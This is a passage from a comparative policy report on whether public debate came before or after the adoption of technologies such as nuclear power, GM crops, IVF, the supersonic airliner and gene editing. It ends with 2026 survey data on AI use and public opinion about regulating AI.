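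He was right that later orders were still undecided. But he also asked whether critics wanted to shut down an industry that already employed some 50,000 people. The industry's existing jobs were already an argument against stopping when reactors supplied only 8% of French electricity.

### Protest without a veto

A group of 400 scientists and economists in Grenoble disputed the plan's official costs and, with the political left, asked for a moratorium. In April 1975, the mayor of Flamanville, a Normandy village on EDF's list of sites, held a local vote, although the government's representative banned the word "referendum". The villagers voted in favour, and EDF built two reactors there.

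Elsewhere the conflict was harsher. In July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville, and one protester died in clashes with the police. Residents of Plogoff, in Brittany, fought the police for weeks in 1980. François Mitterrand cancelled the Plogoff plant after winning the presidency in 1981, but continued most of the programme.

Most polls in the years after Messmer's announcement put support at around 60%, according to Mohorčich. Support dropped to 46% just after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, in April 1986, but was rising again six months later. The French were aware of the danger. Resources' *The accident heard around the world* reports that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, 76% of them considered it serious or catastrophic, and only 13% thought France immune from such an accident.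 French opposition to nuclear power had been falling since 1977, and the accident did not reverse the decline.

Mohorčich suggests that people become more comfortable with reactors once their country has them. As evidence, he notes that confidence in nuclear regulators is higher in countries with nuclear programmes. That comparison is weak, because countries whose citizens already trusted engineers may have been more willing to build. The decline in French opposition during construction is slightly better evidence, though fear of depending on foreign oil could also explain it. French support later fell. Morris and Jungjohann report that by 2015 the French were about evenly split on nuclear power, and 53% backed a plan to cut its share of electricity to half.

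After skipping the debate, France also built more nuclear plants than it needed, according to Global Chance, a French association critical of nuclear power. In 1973 the official advisory commission expected the country to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985, but actual use was 303. EDF cancelled none of its plant orders. An open inquiry in 1974 might not have produced a better forecast, but it would have let people with no stake in selling reactors question the official one.

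### American orders fell before the accident

The American government promoted nuclear power just as eagerly. President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, and the next year Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". *Three Strikes and Out* (Ebinger, 2016) dates the commercial boom from 1963, when a New Jersey utility ordered the first commercial-scale plant.

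Expert warnings came early. In 1957, the year the first American commercial plant opened, the Commission published a study of possible accidents, partly to show how unlikely they were, but critics focused on its worst case, in which 3,400 people would die. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) later complained that the Commission had never completed a test of the emergency cooling system and was relying on computer models.

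Public controversy grew plant by plant, because each needed a licence that opponents could contest. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how activists at Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire taught themselves reactor engineering and regulatory law. They could delay a plant for years. Diablo Canyon was due to start up in 1973, and its opponents were still fighting it in 1984, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* (1985).

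On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, and Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected deaths at zero. Energy Information Administration figures show that reactor orders had collapsed four years before the accident, though many people still blame it for the industry's decline.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Nuclear share of electricity |
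|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 6.1% |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9.0% |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 11.8% |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 12.5% |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 11.3% |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 12.6% |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 19.0% |

Utilities had cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978, 43% of all cancellations up to 2003. The nuclear share of electricity kept rising after the accident because utilities were finishing plants they had ordered before 1974.

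Opinion also began to shift before the accident. In the mid-1970s the pollster Harris found three supporters of nuclear power for every opponent, but by October 1978 it found only two. That month, for the first time, a clear majority opposed a plant in their own community, by 56% to 35%. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reports that the accident cut the national lead of supporters over opponents of building more plants from 26 percentage points to one. By January 1980 the lead had recovered to 12 points. Only 15 to 20% of Americans wanted to close every plant.

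Those answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Across 12 poll questions that mentioned safety, opposition to building more plants varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much assurance of safety the question gave. Many Americans evidently had no firm view except that they wanted reactors to be safe.

Chernobyl had a more lasting effect than Three Mile Island. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, describes Americans as ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% favoured it. By the time Chernobyl hardened opinion, though, American utilities had ordered no reactors for eight years.

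### Cost and demand, or opposition?

The best explanation for the collapse of 1974 and 1975 is that utilities no longer needed so many plants and could not easily pay for them. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) shows that growth in electricity use slowed from about 7% a year to around 3% in the early 1970s. This lengthened the time demand would take to double from ten years to 23. By 1975 utilities had 35% more capacity than they needed at peak times, compared with their usual target of 15 to 20%.

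Utilities were also short of money. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes an official report that utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects in 1974 because of worsening finances and lower demand forecasts. They postponed coal plants too, which opposition to nuclear power cannot explain. Interest rates then rose to around 20% by 1980, which added heavily to the cost of plants that take years to build before they earn anything.

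Opposition still mattered, partly because it raised costs. Lawsuits and new safety rules lengthened construction, which added interest costs. But the industry also caused some of its own overruns by starting to build reactors when as little as a tenth of the design was complete. Costs also rose in France, where opponents had much less power to delay a plant. Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to build, but they doubt that anyone will ever work out exactly how much each cause contributed.

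Others give the accident and the opposition more weight. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak*, single out the growing influence of activists and the mass media as a reason for the lack of new orders after 1979. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. This is hard to reconcile with the record, since orders had already dried up and the number of working reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. The accident may help explain why utilities did not start ordering again once interest rates fell, though they also had spare capacity until at least 1984.

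### How a technology's image can flip

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use nuclear power as a main example of how an industry can lose political protection quickly after decades of security. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for a well-known book, set out the argument:

1. While the public is enthusiastic about a technology, its supporters build institutions that favour it. The result is a "policy monopoly".
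2. Critics promote a different image of the technology, such as danger instead of cheap power.
3. They take the issue to other institutions, or "venues", where the supporters have less control.
4. Each new venue brings more attention and more critics, so change comes in a burst.

The first step fits American nuclear power well. The Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to both regulate and promote the industry, but it gave most of its attention to weapons and promotion, according to an official history on the website of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded it as regulator. In Congress, a single joint committee controlled atomic policy, an arrangement that Power Magazine calls "an atomic autocracy".

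The monopoly then broke up within a few years. In 1971 a federal court ordered the Commission to weigh the environmental effects of each plant. Congress voted in 1974 to split the Commission, separating regulation from promotion, and stripped the joint committee of its powers in 1977. In 1976 California banned new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste.

All of this happened before Three Mile Island, and before most Americans had turned against nuclear power. A 1976 survey quoted in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* found 48% in favour of more plants and 31% against. Such polls do not support Baumgartner and Jones's claim that by the mid-1970s Americans were as convinced of nuclear power's dangers as they had once been of its promise. Courts, legislators and activists changed their view of nuclear power first, and the general public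 followed about a decade later. *Beyond Public Opinion*, a study of American states, likewise concludes that public opinion is not the main influence on nuclear policy.

The theory also helps to explain why France was different. French critics raised many of the same doubts, but few institutions could act on them. The government controlled the utility, the regional councils could only advise, and the Assembly debated the plan without voting on it. Mohorčich cites the sociologist Alain Touraine, who observed that local representatives in France were expected to pass on the wishes of the national government, rather than the other way round. American politicians could also abandon nuclear power more easily because the United States had large reserves of coal and oil.

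### Two countries put it to a vote

Austria began building a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1972. Protests grew as the plant neared completion, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum, expecting to win. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted against opening the plant, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Some conservatives probably voted no to hurt Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign. He stayed in office and won the next election with a larger majority.

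Parliament banned nuclear power that December and added the ban to the constitution in 1999. The finished plant never opened. Few societies have stopped a technology this late in construction but before its first use.

The Three Mile Island accident led Sweden's main parties to agree to a referendum, which took place on 23 March 1980. Six reactors already supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and another six were finished or under construction. All three options on the ballot ended in closure. Two would complete the 12 reactors and then phase them out gradually, and together they won 58% of the vote. The third, which would have closed the working reactors within ten years, won 39%.

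After the 1980 referendum, Sweden's parliament set a 2010 deadline for closing all the country's reactors. Sweden first doubled its number of reactors to 12, and by the deadline it had closed only two. In 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Owners later shut four more because they were losing money. In 2025, 45 years after the referendum, parliament approved state loans and price guarantees for new reactors.

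### The revival of 2025 and 2026

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it for economic reasons. According to Physics Today, official forecasters in 2021 still expected American nuclear capacity to shrink by 2050, partly because gas was cheap and demand for electricity was growing slowly.

Data centres changed forecasts of electricity demand. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that their electricity use would more than double by 2030. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from the closed Three Mile Island reactor if its owner restarted it. The federal government lent the owner $1 billion for the work in November 2025. Google made a similar deal for a closed plant in Iowa. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with three companies that could support up to 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2035,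 roughly the output of six large reactors.

In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and told regulators to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Pew surveys had already found a rise in the share of Americans in favour of more nuclear plants, from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Cost is still the main obstacle to new construction. The two newest American reactors, both in Georgia, opened seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

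France is also expanding nuclear power again. In March 2023 its lower house voted 402 to 130 for a nuclear plan that includes six new reactors, according to EU Reporter's *French parliament votes nuclear plan with large majority*. This time an independent commission had organised a national public debate. But the Senate passed the bill in January, a month before the debate ended, and the commission's president protested.

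In Japan, the owner of the Fukushima plant, where three reactors melted down after the 2011 tsunami, restarted a reactor in another region in January 2026. More than 140,000 residents of that region had petitioned for a referendum on the restart, but the regional assembly refused to hold one.

### When does a vote last?

Building without asking the public can end in acceptance or rejection. France kept its nuclear programme, but Austria's Zwentendorf plant never opened. The French government kept the decision away from voters until most people were using nuclear electricity, whereas Kreisky asked Austrians about a single plant that supplied nobody. A change of 15,000 votes would have opened the plant, so chance also played a part.

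The result of Austria's referendum has lasted for nearly half a century, and no major party there wants to reverse it. Austrian legislators acted within weeks, and keeping the plant closed took no electricity away from anyone. Swedish legislators set a deadline 30 years away and let companies finish six more reactors before then, so the closures became harder to carry out each year. The Swedish ballot also had no option to keep nuclear power indefinitely, which made it easier for later politicians to argue that the result no longer bound them.

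Even a clear referendum result may not end the debate. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, after Fukushima, but in 2025 their government proposed a law to bring it back.

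## What decides whether debate or adoption comes first

The table below dates the main stages of debate and adoption in the five histories. Cars have two rows because Americans argued first about the street and later about crash safety. GM crops and nuclear power each have two rows because their paths differed between countries. The binding decision listed is the first one made in response to the public controversy. A blank means there is no reliable date.

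| Case | First use | 10% adoption | 50% adoption | Expert warning | Public controversy | Binding decision | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: use of streets (US) | By 1900 | About 1915 | 1920s | | 1910s–1920s | 1925 | By 1930 |
| Cars: crash safety (US) | By 1900 | About 1915 | 1920s | 1959 | 1965–66 | 1966 | By 1976 |
| Social media (US) | 1997 | 2006 | 2011 | 2005 | 2006, 2018 | 2026, if a court approves | None |
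| IVF (UK) | 1978 | Not reached | Not reached | 1972 | 1978 | 1990 | By 2000 |
| GM crops (US) | 1994 | 1997 | About 1999 | 1974 | By 2012 | 2016 | |
| GM crops (EU) | 1996 | Not reached | Not reached | 1974 | 1996–99 | 1999 | None |
| Nuclear power (US) | 1957 | 1976–77 | Not reached | 1957 | Early 1970s | 1976 | None |
| Nuclear power (France) | | After 1975 | By 1990 | | 1975 | 1981, one site | |

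Figures for the adoption of GM crops cover soybean land in the United States and all farmland in Europe. The settlement dates for crash safety and IVF are based on a rough test of ten years without repeal.

### What holds in most cases

Experts warned about the technology before it reached 10% adoption in five of the six rows that have a date for that level. The exception is crash safety, where Moynihan and Nader published more than 40 years after cars reached it. But only the warnings about IVF and genetic engineering came before first use, and early warnings often concerned something other than the later dispute. The 1974 letter on genetic engineering was about bacteria in laboratories and the 2005 study of Facebook was about privacy, while the later disputes were about food and teenagers' mental health.

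Public controversy never came before first use. It came before the 10% marker in four rows, at about the same time in two and later in two. Most of the sudden controversies had a trigger event, such as the birth of Louise Brown or the arrival of mixed soya soon after the BSE scandal. Opposition to American nuclear power instead grew plant by plant for years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

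Only three rows have a settlement, and it comes last in all three, though the ten-year test guarantees that for two of them. The dates of binding decisions also depend on which laws count. If older laws such as Section 230 or the European approval rules of 1990 were included, social media and European GM crops would both have had binding rules before first use.

### Six explanations

Whether debate comes first should depend partly on who decides to adopt, because a ministry can wait for a debate in a way that millions of separate users cannot. Social media fits this explanation best. Anyone online could join, and about half of American teenagers had done so by the time the House passed its first bill on social networks. French nuclear power fits worst, since central control also makes a debate easier to skip. One government made the decision and could easily have held a debate first, but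 it did not.

A gatekeeper gives critics somewhere to object before a technology spreads. GM crops in Europe are the clearest example, because a few member states could stall approvals under rules that predated large-scale planting. The gatekeeper's independence seems to matter as much as its existence. American nuclear power fits the pattern least well because, although every reactor needed a licence, the licensing agency also promoted the industry for years.

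Adoption is likely to come before debate if users see a clear benefit. European shoppers saw no benefit in GM food and largely lost access to it, while most of those with an opinion on GM medicines supported them. American shoppers gained just as little from GM soybeans, yet the crop spread quickly in the United States. User benefit explains the American case only if "users" means the farmers who bought the seed.

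Debate should come earlier when a technology harms bystanders, because people who never chose it have a reason to object. Cars are the best evidence for this. Most of the people they killed in cities were pedestrians, and the dispute over cars in the streets began while most households had none. The dispute over protecting people inside cars came four decades later. IVF fits this explanation badly, because controversy began with the first birth although no bystander had been hurt. Opponents of IVF would answer that the embryo is the bystander, but then the explanation depends on the embryo's moral status, which is the question in dispute.

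Debate should also start early when people can see a technology being used. Nearly all Americans had heard of the first IVF birth within two weeks. Social media fits this pattern worst. Everyone could see teenagers using it years before the main dispute about their mental health, and long before anyone could see the harm.

The last explanation is that adoption can happen too quickly for debate to come first. Genetically modified soybeans went from 10% to 50% of the American crop in about two years, before half the public had heard much about biotechnology. But speed cannot explain why the debate over crash safety came so late. Cars took roughly a decade to go from 10% to 50% adoption, and the debate came 40 years after that.

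### Why five cases cannot separate six causes

Each of the six explanations fits at least one case well and fails in at least one other. Each cause may matter only in combination with others, but five cases are too few to show which combinations matter. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. A statistical model that gave each cause a weight would have to estimate six weights and a constant from five data points, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly.

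The eight rows are not independent, so splitting the histories this way helps less than it seems to. For example, European and American GM crops came from the same laboratories and often the same companies.

Comparisons within one technology are more useful because they hold some causes constant. Both disputes over cars took place in the same country, but the people at risk were pedestrians in the first and occupants in the second. This supports the explanation about outsiders, although other things also changed in the 40 years between the disputes. GM soybeans offered shoppers equally little benefit on both sides of the Atlantic, so the lack of benefit cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Approval rules, supermarkets and the BSE scandal may explain the difference, but the comparison does not show which mattered most.

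In *Technology Case Studies Update*, Anthis (2019) reviewed three case studies by Mohorčich, on nuclear power, GM food and biofuels. Biofuels stalled because they never became as cheap as their backers expected, while the other two ran into problems after they had reached the market. Anthis concluded that this variation limits how far the findings can be trusted. He suggested a large spreadsheet of technologies, recording features such as the date of first sale and whether consumers buy the product directly. That would be the right way to test the six explanations, provided it included technologies nobody argued about.

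### The cases that lists of controversies leave out

All five histories concern technologies that people both used and fought over, and that choice affects the answer. Suppose that out of 100 technologies, 50 spread without serious dispute, 30 spread and become controversial after 10% adoption, 10 become controversial earlier but spread anyway, and early opposition stops the last 10. A historian who studies only the widespread, controversial technologies has 40 cases and finds that debate came late in 75% of them. Including the 10 that opponents stopped lowers the figure to 60%, and including the 50 that caused no serious dispute lowers it to 30%.

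Scholars usually start with technologies that caused disputes. *Controversies involving science and technology* (2010) lists nuclear fallout, the test ban treaty, the antiballistic missile, nuclear power and the supersonic airliner as prominent American examples. The airliner's inclusion shows that researchers remember some technologies that opponents stopped, at least when the fight was loud. They are more likely to miss a project that a funder quietly dropped, or a product such as LED lighting that spread with little argument.

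Adding older cases does not remove the bias if researchers choose those for their controversies too. Anderson (2023), in *Rare Opportunity or History Revisited?*, picked the telegraph because it had provoked so much public debate. It came into wide commercial use in the 1840s. Many Americans first saw it as a defence against monopoly, but within a few decades Western Union controlled the whole American network and critics were calling for nationalisation. The telegraph is therefore another case in which an early expectation was wrong and dispute followed use, but because it was chosen for its controversy, it cannot show how common that sequence is.

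### The American supersonic airliner

Four technologies that governments or scientists restrained early provide a partial check. The best documented is the American supersonic transport (SST), an airliner meant to fly at more than twice the speed of sound. Such an aircraft produces a shock wave that people hear as an explosive boom across a strip of ground tens of miles wide along its supersonic route.

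Officials knew about the sonic boom before the supersonic transport (SST) project began. *The Supersonic Transport*, a 1970s case history openly sympathetic to the project's critics, reports that government studies and congressional hearings discussed the boom between 1960 and 1963. President Kennedy backed the SST in June 1963, largely because Britain and France were developing Concorde. He told Congress that unsolved technical problems, poor economics or too much public disturbance from the boom might justify changing or ending the project.

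In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed the 300,000 residents of Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. In a poll at the end, 73% thought they could learn to live with the booms. But more than 15,000 people had complained, and almost 5,000 had filed claims for broken glass and plaster. The test booms averaged 1.3 pounds of pressure per square foot. As Boeing struggled with the design of its planned supersonic aircraft, the plane's weight more than doubled, and its expected boom grew to 2 pounds per square foot at cruising speed and 3.5 while accelerating.

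Organised opposition began in March 1967, when William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard-MIT physics laboratory, and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from his home in the evenings and sent press releases to some 200 newspapers. In 1969 President Nixon commissioned two reviews of the programme. Both were unfavourable, and one recommended ending it, but Nixon continued the programme and Congress approved its funding by a wide margin.

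The SST became a national issue only in 1970, an election year in which concern about the environment was growing. That December the Senate rejected further funding by 52 votes to 41. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported that the House did the same in March 1971, by 215 to 204. Time's *How the SST Died* gives the Senate's vote later that month as 51 to 46. The House reversed its decision in May, but the Senate struck out the $85.3 million by 58 votes to 37, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*.

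By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion and airlines had ordered 122 aircraft, according to HistoryLink, but no American SST ever flew.

Here, unlike in any of the five histories, public controversy came before first use. But critics already had real evidence of the harm from Oklahoma City. Opponents also had several chances to win, because Congress had to keep approving the money. And the aircraft was a poor investment. According to the case history, Congress stopped the project mainly because it had better uses for the money, and expert testimony on the weak economics decided the vote. A profitable airliner with private backers might well have survived the same protests.

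The restraint may not be permanent. The FAA also banned civil supersonic flight over land, in 1973 according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA proposes new framework for supersonic overland flight*. That rule, based on the aircraft of the 1960s, has lasted for more than half a century, but in 2026 the FAA proposed replacing it with a noise standard, arguing that newer flight techniques can keep the boom from reaching the ground. An executive order requires the agency to issue final noise standards by June 2027.

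### Cloning, gene editing and mirror life

Scientists had discussed human cloning since the 1960s, but public controversy began in February 1997, when a Scottish institute announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within two weeks. European governments began signing a treaty against it in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States has never passed a federal ban. A few groups claimed to have cloned a baby, but none produced proof.

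The cloning of Dolly the sheep triggered the debate over human cloning, so people could discuss a concrete possibility before anyone had used it on humans. But they gave up very little by holding back. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the same thing in women would have been reckless even if it were legal, and infertile couples already had IVF.

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit. In December 2015 an international summit of scientists in Washington called it irresponsible to use the technique for pregnancies until it was safe and had broad public support. But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

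Experts therefore gave their warning three years before first use but failed to prevent that use. The reaction afterwards was more effective, since no wave of imitators followed. As with IVF in Britain, restraint came between first use and wide use. The case also shows that a consensus among scientists can do little to stop a scientist who ignores it.

Debate over mirror life has the longest lead on adoption so far. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such an organism could be exceptionally dangerous. If one escaped, it might kill people and spread through animals and plants. According to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could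 Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, they wanted nobody to try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that the danger was not real.

Some of the scientists who warned against mirror cells had been trying to build them. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* says they included recipients of a $3 million federal grant awarded for that purpose in 2019. The warning is more credible because they gave up their own research goal.

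Mirror life may still be ten to 30 years away, and policy discussion is only beginning, according to Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. There has been no wide public controversy and no general ban. In Think Global Health's *mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, signatories of a later statement argue that scientists' self-restraint is not enough without lasting policy, and the case of the gene-edited twins suggests they are right. But deciding what to restrict will be difficult. Individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, according to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, so a ban on the whole field would sacrifice useful research.

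These cases show that public controversy can come before first use. They can't show how often early restraint succeeds, because they were chosen because restraint occurred, which is the same selection error in reverse. They also share a combination of conditions that most of the five histories lacked: only a few laboratories or companies could build the technology, most of them depended on public money or scientific reputation, and no large group of users would miss it. Those conditions make it easy for debate to affect the outcome, but they don't provide separate evidence about gatekeepers, users or speed.

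### Does debate fade before governments make rules?

Even an early debate may achieve little if the public loses interest first. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans rarely pay close attention to a problem for long. He described five stages:

1. The problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that someone can fix the problem quickly.
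3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from many of them.
4. They become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another problem takes their attention.
5. The problem stays in the background and sometimes attracts interest again.

Downs thought that only some problems follow this course, most likely those that hurt a minority (usually less than 15% of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting enough to stay in the news. His example for the third stage was the car, which causes congestion and smog but gives millions of people mobility they want to keep. The 1966 vehicle safety law largely avoided this obstacle by placing its requirements on manufacturers.

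*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* is the best test of whether public attention has lasting effects after it fades. It counts 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. This activity peaked with public concern or just after it, then fell but stayed above its earlier level. In five policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

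This supports Downs's view that institutions created while the public is paying attention outlast that attention. His own example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the government set up for the War on Poverty and which still existed when he wrote. It lasted only a few more years under that name, and the government abolished its successor in 1981. The count groups events by decade, so it cannot show whether interest faded a year before a rule or a year after. It also covers only areas in which the government created something, so it leaves out problems that people forgot before anyone acted.

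Social media posed a problem of that kind. The 2006 House bill on children's access to social networks stalled in the Senate, and Congress did not return to the idea while alarm about online predators was at its height. In Britain, by contrast, voluntary licensing and the researchers' campaign probably helped keep IVF on the agenda for the six years between the Warnock report and the law.

The SST shows that public attention can affect a decision if the decision comes up while people are still watching. The project's supporters in the Senate had protected it for years by trading favours. An aide to one of them explained that this works only when the public is not watching, and by December 1970 the public was watching. The programme needed more money at that point, which required a vote, so opponents did not have to persuade anyone to put the question on the agenda. Advocates of car safety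 were also lucky with their timing, because General Motors apologised to Nader while a safety bill was already before Congress.

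## Where public debate and adoption of AI stand in late 2026

About half of American adults use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Far fewer use AI nearly every day or let it do a whole piece of work. Public debate about AI therefore appears to be happening after casual use became common but before deeper use has.

### How many people and firms use AI

| Kind of use | Newest US figure | What the question counted |
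|---|---|---|
| Any use of chatbots | 49% of adults (February 2026) | Current use, however rare |
| Near-daily use | 19% of adults (August 2026) | Use on at least six days a week |
| Use at work | 50% of employees (February 2026) | Use at least a few times a year |
| Use by firms | 24.6% of firms (September–October 2026) | Use in any business function in the last two weeks |
| Whole tasks | 20% of workers (July 2026) | AI does all or nearly all of a task that a coworker or contractor used to do |

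For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew asked 5,119 adults how often they use chatbots. In earlier surveys, Pew had asked whether people had ever used one. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) compares the 49% who use chatbots in the new survey with 33% in 2024, but the change in wording makes that comparison rough. People who tried a chatbot once and gave up would probably count only under the old question, so the share who have ever tried one is probably above half.

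Estimates of daily use vary more. In Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), 24% of adults surveyed in February said they used chatbots daily. In March, Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found that 50% had used an AI service in the past week. But when Ipsos (2026) asked those users "about how many days" they had done so, only 16% answered six or seven, which is 8% of all adults. Some people who call themselves daily users may use AI only on workdays. By August, the share of adults using AI at least six days a week had risen to 19%, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. The October survey behind Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) replaced the top answer with "5 or more days", so it doesn't show how many adults used AI at least six days a week.

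The figure of 50% of U.S. workers using AI comes from a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees. It includes people who use AI a few times a year (The Common Sense, *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, 2026). Only 13% of the employees surveyed used it daily (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026).

For firms, the best source is a Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. It first asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts it at 24.6% by early October 2026. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super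 Intelligence”* that it was about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees. Willison also found that an executive order has changed the question again. Since 19 October it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", which may affect the answers.

Other surveys give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but that figure covers only businesses in the records of Ramp, a payments company (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. But a firm can count as an adopter long before AI changes how it works. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or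 productivity over the previous three years.

The nearest measure of the use of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, is *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). Epoch AI asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. One in five said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to someone else. The highest share for any single task was 7.1%, for data analysis. Software design was the only task for which at least 10% of the people doing it had AI do most or all of the work.

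### From specialists' warnings to open letters

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who give a goal to a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure it is the goal they really want. Other specialists later documented harm from systems already on sale. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 35% of the time, but less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men. The two kinds of warning need different remedies, and specialists still argue about which deserves more attention.

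The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 triggered public controversy over AI. By July 2023, according to Pew, 18% of American adults had used it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory did so. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hollywood writers went on strike that month, partly over AI, and in September won a contract that limits its use.

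In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories, who soon numbered more than 100,000, wanted a ban on developing it until it had "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The statement gave no method for measuring public buy-in, but polls are the obvious candidate.

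### What the autumn polls found

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Thirty percent would stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% would slow it down.

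In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but majorities of both parties in its sample wanted more regulation. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of the 2,980 people in a University of Southern California survey said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The share was 68% among Republicans and 73% among people who used AI every day.

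People agree less about who should regulate AI. Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would trust to do it. Independent experts came first with 48%, while 33% chose a new federal agency, and AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well. Confidence in the government also seems to depend on who runs it. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%.

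Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll gave similar priority in AI policy to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but they differed over environmental harm and competition with other countries. The difference over competition matters for safety rules because a common argument against such rules is that they would make the United States fall behind China.

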